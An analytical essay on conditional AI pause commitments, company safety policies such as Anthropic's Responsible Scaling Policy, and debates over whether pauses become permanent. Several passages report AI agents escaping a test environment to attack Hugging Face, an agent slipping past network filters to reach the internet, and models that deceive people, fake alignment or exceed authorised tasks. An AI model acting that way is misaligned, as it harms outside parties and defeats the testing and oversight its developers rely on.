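Much of this is aimed at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors. They hold, as Casper and colleagues quote them, that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" policies only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. They ask for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do with existing technology. They also ask for a blueprint that matches possible policies to different conditions in society, which is close to a conditional strategy.

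The case for such a standard is that a mistaken restriction burdens people, and a government that acts on a guess can't tell them what they are getting in return. Casper and colleagues object mainly that the requests are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have met them. If nobody can say what would count as enough evidence, a policymaker can always ask for more. They also complain that five of the seventeen co-authors had commercial ties that the article didn't disclose. That is a fair reason to read the article more carefully, but not to conclude that it's wrong.

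The two groups disagree less than their tone suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also call for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, which overlap with several of the 15 goals, but they don't say what regulators should do about them. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. So both groups would let some heavy restrictions wait, and they mainly disagree about whether the law should compel companies to produce evidence in the meantime.

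A pause is about as substantive as a rule can be, so neither side has a ready answer when the evidence doesn't show whether a trigger has been met. Anthropic already publishes risk assessments, supports trials and lets outsiders review its reasoning, and it still can't tell how dangerous its models are in biology. Compulsory disclosure would help most with companies that do less, but it wouldn't make a slow trial finish before the next model comes out.

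### Conditions that nobody agreed to

If the evidence never quite settles whether a trigger has been met, developers can keep asking for more evidence while their models improve. To keep the standard from shifting, one advocate of a pause has proposed retroactive if-then commitments, in which people imagine what they would have written in 2020 and honour it now. One imagined condition is that AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretends to be aligned. Models have since done this, but development has not halted. The advocate therefore argues that companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies have put them in place.

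These commitments are imaginary, so no developer has broken them. The first company policies of this kind appeared in late 2023, and in September 2024 Karnofsky was still calling if-then commitments "an emerging framework". Anthropic's 2023 policy left its later safety levels largely undefined, hoping to define them when more capable models were closer. Anyone who writes a 2020 list today also knows which items later came true.

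The advocate replies that it doesn't much matter whether models really reached the milestones, because developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting to be sure. The advocate therefore counts one result that admittedly fell short of its condition, because it came close enough to leave some doubt. This rule is consistent, but it makes a poor trigger. Models may sometimes deceive their testers whether alignment is easy or hard, and pausing at a sign that would appear in almost any scenario amounts to acting now. That may be the right policy, but the advocate has to argue for it directly and can't defend it by appealing to a promise that nobody made.

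The complaint has more force when a developer changes a threshold it had already set. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The company had already dropped its commitment to pause. A new threshold isn't necessarily weaker, and definitions written when models were mostly chat interfaces may be a poor fit for systems that run code and act on their own. But when one company writes the trigger, runs the tests and revises the definition as its models approach it, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a revision corrects the definition or weakens it.

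### Whether ambiguity leads to delay or precaution

The effect of an unclear result depends on who has to prove what. If a developer must show that a model's risk is low before going ahead, an unclear result means the safeguards apply. If a government can restrict developers only after seeing that the risk is high, the same result means no new restrictions.

In May 2025 Anthropic held itself to the stricter standard and added safeguards it might not have needed, including classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. This counts against the simplest form of the deferral critique, in which ambiguity always leads to delay. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers didn't cover those conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

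Anthropic says it could also introduce the safeguards alone without undue burden, but that the protections it had envisaged for more capable models might be impossible without help from others. It cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic changed the policy when precaution would have meant stopping.

Anthropic says ambiguity did the most damage to its efforts to get help from others. It had hoped to reach a threshold, show the world the evidence and call for action across the industry. Instead it had to argue from its own uncertainty, which made a weak case. Karnofsky expected this situation to last a long time and thought a company that paused alone during it would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm. This explanation is convenient for a company that would rather not pause. Anthropic also blames a political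 climate hostile to regulation, so it's hard to say how much difference clearer evidence would have made.

Under a conditional strategy, testers are more likely to find out in time whether a trigger has been met for hacking than for biological weapons. To test hacking, they can give a model a computer to break into, see whether it succeeds and try again the same day, without recruiting novices or waiting for cells to grow. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal evaluations showed that it had crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Misalignment may be harder still to test for, because a misaligned model could behave well when it recognises a test.

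## How a company can set a trigger and then not act on it

Even when a test result is clear, the company still has to do what it promised, at the moment when it has the most to lose by doing so. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan can be the best option when it is made but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened in between. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a well-known example in 1977. A government wants to keep houses off a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. People build there anyway because they expect the government to protect their houses once they are built, and it does.

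A promise to pause can fail in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains trust worth 8 units from recruits, customers and regulators by promising to pause. There is a 20 percent chance that one of its models will meet the trigger, and the company would then lose 30 units by pausing. The expected loss from keeping the promise is 6 units, so a sincere company has reason to make it. Three years later a model meets the trigger. The company has already gained its 8 units, and it would still lose 30 by pausing but perhaps only 10, in lost trust, by breaking the promise. So it carries on, even though it meant to keep the promise when it made it.

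The company will keep its promise to pause only if breaking it would hurt the company more than pausing would. Growth makes the promise harder to keep, because a company with more customers and investors loses more by stopping.

A company may also drop a promise because it has learned something new, such as that a pause would do no good. The two cases look much alike from outside. One rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the company could have foreseen its reasons when it made the promise.

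### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case, because it was the first policy of its kind and the company has published every version. The first version, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, meaning stop making them more capable, whenever its safeguards fell behind.

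Under the procedure, staff would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. They would set the tests to give a warning when the model was still about a sixfold increase short of the danger point. If a model set off a warning before the next level's security was ready, the company would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it hadn't been, training would not resume until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, staff would lock down its weights while senior executives considered deleting them.

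Some of the provisions would have helped with time inconsistency. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which would have made a promise to pause easier to keep. Any change to the policy needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. The escape clause was narrow. Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, but only in consultation with governments.

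In a footnote, Anthropic also said that it might lower a model's safety level if society's defences improved, but that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called its pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally. That publicity made the commitment harder to abandon. But ASL-4 and above were still undefined, so nobody could say in 2023 how much the company had promised to give up.

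### How the wording loosened

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was stricter in one respect, because it required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic still promised to pause training if a model needed better security than the company had in place.

The escape clause, however, became much wider. The old one applied only if a "clearly bad actor" was threatening catastrophe. Under the new one, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add only a little to the world's risk, which is close to the argument it had rejected in the 2023 footnote. In return, it would have to acknowledge the overall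 danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Practical difficulties explain some of the other changes. In the first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to show the sixfold buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the testing interval from three months to six and said the old schedule had made teams put frequent testing ahead of better methods. It also dropped the fixed buffer because nobody could measure it with confidence.

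In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that belonged to the level below, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. In May it activated ASL-3 and removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the biological danger came mostly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and hardly at all from the few employees who might steal one.

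Each of these changes has a reasonable defence. But the company made them as it neared the point where the old wording would have become burdensome, which is when time inconsistency predicts such changes. The timing alone can't show whether the company was avoiding its commitment or fixing a flawed policy, because a policy's practical faults also tend to appear when people start carrying it out.

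### Version 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. It now only recommends that the industry have security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's own commitments are mostly to maintain the protections it already has.

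Besides the ambiguous test results and the safeguards it could not build alone, Anthropic gave competition as a reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the same passage, which remains in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing in advance for a conflict between its promise and its competitive position.

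Anthropic replaced the commitment with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals such as research into unusually strong security. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress on these goals, but they are "not hard commitments". Risk Reports come out every three to six months, cover both released models and those in internal use, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify continuing.

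Karnofsky's account suggests that Anthropic could have foreseen some of its reasons in 2023, but not all of them. He says he overestimated how well tests would inform the world about danger, which is a real discovery. But he already thought in 2023 that no company could protect its models from state-backed thieves if powerful AI came soon. He had hoped that companies would push back on impossible targets, or that somebody would "figure something out". As the promise came closer to falling due, the company learned little on this point that he hadn't suspected at the start.

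Karnofsky also says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies, and that escape clauses were part of the idea from the beginning. That is true of his own writing, and METR's 2023 introduction to these policies suggested a clause for developers whose rivals didn't pause. But Anthropic's first policy didn't adopt that clause. Karnofsky grants that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and several people who followed the policy closely say Anthropic employees told them that it had. One critic complains that a company hasn't committed to very much if it may change a commitment whenever its leaders stop liking it, and this complaint is hard to answer.

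### Whether honesty was worth the loss of the promise

Williams and Freund assess the change in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They disliked it at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment, pause when required, and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer more transparency. They prefer the last option because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than maintain a promise it won't honour.

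They also give reasons to worry. The commitment had raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and a pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously. Admitting to unacceptable risk in a report that justifies a release won't cause the same alarm. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and it must get outside review only in narrow circumstances. If the real problem is that companies can't act alone, Anthropic ought to be pushing harder for regulation.

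Williams and Freund were less troubled than others by the loss of the commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If the chance was close to zero, the company gave up very little. But a promise can be worth keeping even if it will probably fail. If this one raised the chance of a necessary pause from 5 percent to 20 percent, for example, it would still fail four times in five, but it would do more good than most Roadmap goals are likely to do. On the other hand, Karnofsky argued that the promise was already distorting the company's risk assessments.

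They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. OpenAI mostly did the opposite later that year.

Dropping its pause commitment brought Anthropic some public criticism. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement's main charge is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, but the organisers also cited the dropped pause commitment. The share offering went ahead. People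 with such different views presumably signed for different reasons, so it's hard to say how much of the anger was about the broken promise. The criticism came nine months after Anthropic broke the promise, and it looks small beside what the company would lose in a pause lasting years.

### What remains of Anthropic's commitment to delay

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, which any company can do without a policy. It then gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which does make the company easier to hold to account.

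The July revision changed the threshold for automated AI research. AI tools can now make research dramatically faster without the model crossing the threshold, if something else slows research down enough that overall progress stays level. Anthropic's explanation is plausible. It says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define.

Some promises to delay remain in an appendix. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and clearly leads the field, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it isn't in the lead but every rival near that level has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

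Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic expects that situation and gave it as its reason for abandoning the old commitment, but says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case. Williams and Freund point out that the company used to start with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't match them, but now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

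### The escape clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. The second requirement amounts to a conditional pause, because a developer without the safeguards can't continue without breaking it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders may reject them, subject to oversight by a board committee.

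The April 2025 Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to meet new legal requirements, describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach.

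Google DeepMind said in the 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that it would pause deployment or development, or take extra precautions, if a model neared a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. It also warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic reached much the same position a year later.

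All three companies have therefore left themselves a way to continue if a competitor refuses to stop. The policies still have some value, because this exception doesn't apply when the rival is behind or equally careful. But each company decides for itself whether the exception applies, and it will be deciding when a pause looks most damaging to the company.

### When companies did stop

Companies have also acted on their triggers. The clearest example is Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The company was following its 2024 rule for cases where it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, so it had written down both the trigger and the response seven months earlier.

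It took a lot of work, too. Staff had to build classifiers into the company's products, keep them running cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and get partners that offered the models elsewhere to apply the same rules. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have become as resistant to misuse without something like the policy, although he isn't sure the result was worth the effort. He concludes that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable. In terms of the earlier example, complying with ASL-3 was easier than facing the embarrassment of failing to, while complying with ASL-4 threatened to be far harder. A pause is the response most likely to be harder than facing the embarrassment.

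In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI did pause reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two causes. The company's AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement.

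A written trigger explains part of this response. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have Critical capabilities. It then required monitoring whenever the model used tools and imposed its strictest security on work with Astra, and many projects had to wait until they met the new standard. This fits the framework's rule about safeguards during development, which OpenAI applied without waiting for proof. But the first restrictions came immediately after the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI doesn't say that the framework required the two-week pause. It says it wanted time to meet its own standards and needed an approach that went beyond the framework. The pause looks like a decision the company's leaders made partly because of the written threshold.

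The next pause had even less to do with a threshold. On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run and "subsequently decided to pause" all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. In its safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe, the company had assumed that the model could not reach the internet. Because it had stated this assumption in advance, it could recognise at once that the assumption had failed, but it doesn't seem to have stated what it would do in that event. It did set a condition for restarting, which was to confirm that the gap was closed and attack the system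 again to check. The pause ended on 1 October.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that the security improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The August pause was real but didn't fix the problem, so a critic could fairly say it ended too soon.

OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model would miss its planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal also reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI had announced in August that it would demand stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, so some kind of standard existed before the decision. But OpenAI had published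 no numerical trigger for misalignment, so it is unclear whether the standard was a fixed pass mark or a judgement that the results looked bad. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

In February, Karnofsky did not believe that any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly, on its own, because of a policy like Anthropic's. Six months later OpenAI paused on its own. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in all, and OpenAI says that its security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Incidents did more to cause the pauses than the written policy did, so Karnofsky's prediction still holds if read narrowly. But the competitive argument for never stopping alone looks weaker than it did in February, because OpenAI stopped some of its most important work while its rivals continued, and was releasing new models again within weeks.

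A short pause can prove only so much, because nobody had to forgo a generation of models or wait years for security that doesn't yet exist. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since a company whose agents attack outsiders risks lawsuits and lost customers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but "neither is stopping". Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

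The pauses also partly support the deferral critique. In August OpenAI acted on a suspicion about hacking ability, but only after its agents had attacked another company. In September it acted after an agent had reached the internet. People could learn from these incidents because the harm was limited. A strategy that relies on companies stopping after something goes wrong works only if the early accidents are small.

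### "There are no ifs, there are also no thens"

When Karnofsky published his defence of the new policy, Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for AI safety researchers, replied that the whole if-then approach had failed. He recalled that about three years earlier, people worried about AI could either tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and ask for rules to slow it directly, or ask for if-then commitments. Most chose if-then commitments, and this shaped where they worked. Some joined organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, to supply the "ifs", and others went into companies and governments to negotiate the "thens". Habryka concluded, "There are no ifs, there are also no thens", and urged people to work instead on direct regulation, such as legal liability for harm caused by AI and a moratorium on building data centres.

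Taken literally, his claim is wrong about both the "if" and the "then". Hacking tests provide a fairly clear "if", and Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards and the protections OpenAI added to GPT-5.5 were both examples of a "then". He is much closer to the truth about pauses. No leading company now has an unconditional promise to stop, and the company that came closest has withdrawn its commitment. Results from tests for biological weapons and automated research have also been unclear. Karnofsky himself says that regulators have not come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions.

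Habryka also claimed that governments had shown less interest in conditional rules than in direct ones. Karnofsky had seen the reverse, with almost no support for limiting the size of training runs or slowing AI immediately, and rather more for rules based on testing. He argued that if political will had fallen short of what his strategy needed, it had fallen even further short of what an immediate pause would need.

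The disagreement is partly about what counts as direct. Habryka cites the EU's AI Act in support of his view, because developers must comply as soon as it takes effect, whether or not a test has found danger. But its strictest duties for general-purpose models start at a threshold of computing power, and they require developers to assess and reduce risks without capping progress. He also cites California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers liable for some harms, but the governor vetoed it. On the evidence the two men discuss, Karnofsky is right that no major government had chosen to slow AI down, and Habryka is right that none had tied a pause to a capability test. The rules that passed mostly cover disclosure and risk management, which is not what either man mainly hoped for.

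The claim about wasted effort is harder to check. Habryka guessed that about 60 percent of the field's talent and money had moved into conditional plans. Karnofsky replied that interest in testing models came before if-then commitments and that testing has other uses. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments support the second point, since they are informative even though no pause now depends on them. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said that only two or three of its employees had come from full-time technical jobs in AI safety. Another critic named 14 who had been around the field for years. Barnes answered that many of them had never held such a job, and Habryka said he had been thinking just as much of organisers and communicators. Habryka's argument depends on what those people would have achieved by lobbying for direct rules, and even a reliable count wouldn't show that.

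Karnofsky added that a global pause in 2023 would have been a mistake. He argued that, compared with a pause at about the point where Anthropic's original policy implied one, it would have lost years of useful alignment research and removed almost no catastrophic risk. He is probably right about the risk, since the models of 2023 were far less capable than today's and the catastrophe that a pause was meant to prevent has not occurred. Habryka, though, had wanted gradual measures that would slow progress and make a later pause easier, not a sudden global pause in 2023, which he thought impossible to arrange. Ideally, he would have halted progress at about the capabilities he expects in early 2027.

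Karnofsky's comparison also depends on the later pause happening. Waiting from 2023 until models became more dangerous would have been the better plan if companies had then stopped, but the policy he rewrote no longer commits Anthropic to stop.

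## How a temporary restriction can spread and become permanent

If a trigger works and a government stops companies from training more powerful models, someone later has to decide when they may start again. According to the ratchet critique, that decision will come too late or never. Much of the reasoning goes back to the economist Robert Higgs, who argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the US government grew during wars and depressions and shrank only partly afterwards.

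### Higgs's ratchet

*Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* (Higgs, 1985), published two years before the book, divides each episode into five stages: ordinary growth, rapid expansion, a plateau, retrenchment, and ordinary growth again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government's size on some index is 100 and grows by 2 percent a year. A war doubles it to 200, and after five years it has shrunk to 140. Without the war it would have reached about 110. If it now grows at 2 percent again, it will stay about a quarter larger than it would have been. Higgs calls this a ratchet only if the gap lasts. If growth slowed until the government rejoined its old path, the war would have had only a temporary effect.

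Higgs cares more about government authority than about spending. A government that hires more soldiers at market wages gets bigger, but one that drafts them gains a new power over people's lives. He thinks governments in a crisis prefer to use such powers because doing so hides the cost. The public wants quick action and knows little about the options, which gives officials unusual freedom. But voters can see their taxes, and might turn against a policy if taxes covered its full cost. Conscription and price controls keep much of the cost out of the tax bill. A ban on training AI models would do the same, since it would need little public money and the main loss would be inventions that nobody gets to see.

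Government doesn't shrink all the way back after a crisis, partly because agencies and the people they serve defend what they have. Higgs accepts this but thinks it explains too little, because an ambitious politician could make a career of exposing such arrangements. His own explanation is that people who live through a crisis change their minds about what a government may do. The horrors that opponents predicted don't happen, officials get better at running the controls, and some citizens prosper under them.

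A wartime measure can end and still make a later one easier to pass. For example, a federal board protected workers' right to organise during the First World War. Congress wrote nearly the same right into a recovery law in 1933, and into a labour law in 1935 after the Supreme Court struck that law down.

Evidence from other countries moderately supports this. Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, studied 69 countries between 1975 and 2015. Economic slumps led to larger increases in government size and regulation under left-wing governments, and some of the new policies tended to stay in place no matter who governed next. But *And Yet It Grows* describes such cross-country results as mixed, and notes that crises can also lead to deregulation.

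Higgs's theory also concerns government power in general, which officials can use to promote a technology as well as to stop it. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces a paper on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. That paper argues that the government kept funding the vaccines after the emergency had passed. Another paper in the collection describes the United States and China as each treating the other's expansions of state power as a crisis that calls for expanding its own. An AI emergency could set off that kind of ratchet and lead to a state-funded race. A critic who uses Higgs's theory to argue that a pause would become permanent therefore needs reasons that apply to restrictions in particular.

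### Why a restriction can outlast the alarm

One reason is that the public blames officials for accidents much more than for missed benefits. Suppose lifting a restriction would bring benefits worth 100, with a 1 percent chance of an accident that does 2,000 worth of damage. On average the public would gain 80. But if nobody thanks the official for the benefits, and an accident would end the official's career, the official is safer keeping the restriction. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, the blogger Scott Alexander observes that regulators usually prevent both bad things and good things, citing nuclear power, medicines and housing in San Francisco. The bias could be worse with AI, because users would protest at losing a model they relied on but wouldn't know what they had lost if a model was never trained.

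Some people also gain from the restriction. Dudley, who has worked in several US administrations, reviews Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it brings them customers. With AI, safety campaigners would supply the moral argument, while workers who fear for their jobs and companies with older models to sell would stand to gain. The leading developers would have little to gain from a complete halt, since they need stronger models to justify what they have spent. They are more likely to defend a licensing system that small rivals can't afford. Dudley finds that regulatory institutions can either reinforce or counteract these pressures.

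The scope of a rule can grow too. According to the Mercatus Center, American regulations pile up because the political system responds to each major event by adding new rules to the old ones. A rule about AI could spread even if nobody amended it. If a law covers every model whose training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a training run of that size will cost a sixteenth as much after ten years. The law will then reach small companies and universities that it didn't cover before. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, expected companies to exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model. Even sensible regulators would have to keep widening the definition to close those loopholes.

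The conditions for lifting a restriction may be impossible to meet, even if everyone wants it lifted. Matthew Barnett argued in his essay for the same debate that no known method could prove a new AI system safe, because the main worry is that an AI might hide its intentions. He doubted that companies could provide such proof within decades if the law required it. Evidence from 2026 supports him so far, since METR's reviewers didn't think Anthropic's risk report could rule out misalignment. Depending on who has to prove what, the same uncertainty can prevent a restriction from starting or from ending.

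David Manheim, who wanted a moratorium, replied that experts could approve particular systems for particular uses while the rest stayed off limits. He did want oversight of dangerous systems to last indefinitely, and would consider that a success provided that safe systems could be approved.

A pause can also make its own ending more dangerous. Chips keep improving during the pause, so companies can train much larger models as soon as it ends. People in the field call this a compute overhang. Barnett cites estimates that the price of computing halves every two to three years, and that better methods halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. If both trends continued, the same money would buy about 400 times as much effective training after a five-year pause, but less than twice as much after a six-month one. The 400 figure is probably far too high, because research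 on methods would slow if nobody could train big models, but better chips alone would give a factor of four. The danger is therefore real, and a regulator could refuse to lift the pause because of it.

Bostrom adds that a delay could keep being extended even without interest groups. Someone who has decided to swim in cold water may keep putting it off because the shock is immediate and the pleasure comes later. A government could likewise decide "not today" each time the launch date arrives. Repeated delay can also happen when everyone's preferences are consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few more decades will always suit them, and each generation of leaders can pass the decision to the next. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single developer or an international body controlled the timing.

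### Barnett's indefinite pause

Barnett defines an indefinite pause as legal restrictions, with no fixed or predictable end, that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. The restrictions need not last forever. He defines advanced AI as AI that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. He put the chance of such a pause at between 10 and 50 percent.

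He saw three ways it could happen. Governments could write an open-ended ban into law, as many have done with human cloning. They could extend a ban meant to be short, as Germany did after its three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011. Or they could regulate the technology so strictly that hardly anyone built it, even though it was still legal, which is how he described nuclear power in the United States.

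Barnett gives arguments for how a pause could become indefinite, but his percentage is a judgement. He lists some moratoria that ended and some that didn't, but doesn't calculate a rate from them. His definition also includes worthwhile pauses. If researchers needed 15 years to make AI safe and governments then lifted the ban, it would still count as indefinite, provided nobody had known the end date in advance. So even if his range is right, the chance of a needless indefinite pause is somewhat lower.

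Most of the essay is about the downsides of a long pause, beginning with the difficulty of enforcing it. Any country that broke the pause could become enormously rich, and governments can't even agree to get rid of tax havens, where the temptation is smaller. Making every country comply might take a world government, and possibly wars against those that refused to join. Policing would also have to become more intrusive over time. Barnett estimated that human-level AI might eventually need only about 10²⁴ operations to train, an amount of computation that cost around $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban raised the price of hardware by 1,000 percent, a decade of ordinary progress could cancel the increase. Better methods come partly from small experiments and published papers, so governments would have to suppress those too. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly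 require a global police state, whose effects on a society's culture could outlast the pause, though he acknowledged that this was uncertain.

The argument about enforcement is hard to reconcile with the argument about permanence, because a pause that becomes so hard to enforce is likely to collapse. Zach Stein-Perlman made roughly this reply, saying that people and governments would almost certainly rather give up the pause than accept totalitarianism. Alexander agreed that world dictatorship was a silly thing to worry about, since treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep them. He also used a forecasting tool that predicted transformative AI in 2040, and found that even drastic limits on computing delayed it only to 2070. Barnett answers that the objection still counts against a long pause, since the pause will either fail or do great harm. That is fair, but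 a pause that collapses under pressure isn't an example of a temporary restriction becoming permanent.

Another reply accepts that a pause could last but denies that it would be so terrible. The United States built almost no new nuclear plants in the 45 years after 1978 because regulation stifled that industry, while others kept growing. Someone who learned of this in advance might have wrongly predicted a war or a dictatorship. Regulation could stifle AI in the same way, especially because a few companies control key stages of the chip supply chain, and because money and talent would leave a field that could no longer make a profit. The expected loss of money and talent also weakens Barnett's projections, which assume that methods and hardware keep improving at the old pace under a ban.

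The comparison supports a halt of perhaps 50 or 100 years, but has little bearing on one of a thousand. Accepting it also means accepting Barnett's point that ordinary regulation could hold back AI for decades, so it will reassure people who fear a police state more than it reassures people who want the cures. Alexander, who is in the second group, put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, but thought that without AI there was a better than even chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century. He didn't derive that figure from anything, and he still thought short, carefully designed pauses could help.

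Manheim came away from the debate mostly persuaded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He also found it more plausible than before that a crude pause of fixed length would happen, and agreed with Barnett about how bad that might be. He still didn't believe that a policy would stay in force indefinitely once people agreed it was pointless. That is an optimistic view of politics, and Higgs would probably say that people seldom agree that a policy is pointless.

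### What an overrun would cost

Estimates of what a delay would lose vary enormously. Goldman Sachs and other financial institutions have projected that AI could add 2 to 10 percent to world GDP within a few years, while Barnett cites economic models in which people become several orders of magnitude richer. Bostrom focuses on years of life, assuming that people now alive have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching it at once would be better for them than never launching it, as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would drop to 33 percent.

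In his model of timing, the harm from an overrun depends on the starting risk and how quickly safety research reduces it. If the risk starts at 20 percent and halves every year, the best delay is about two and a half years, which raises life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,270. A nine-year pause cancels that gain, and a longer one is worse than not pausing at all. But if the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 14 years, and even a pause of nearly 70 years is better than launching immediately. The ratchet is therefore a serious objection if making AI safe is fairly easy, but a much weaker one if it is hard.

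These results count only people now alive, and Bostrom has said in discussion that he wouldn't defend this as the correct stance. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live, in which case a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk could justify a delay of ten million years. Barnett objects that this view treats existing people as replaceable and assumes that a civilisation delayed for so long would be just as valuable. He asks why human values would survive a million years of cultural change if they are fragile enough for AI to ruin.

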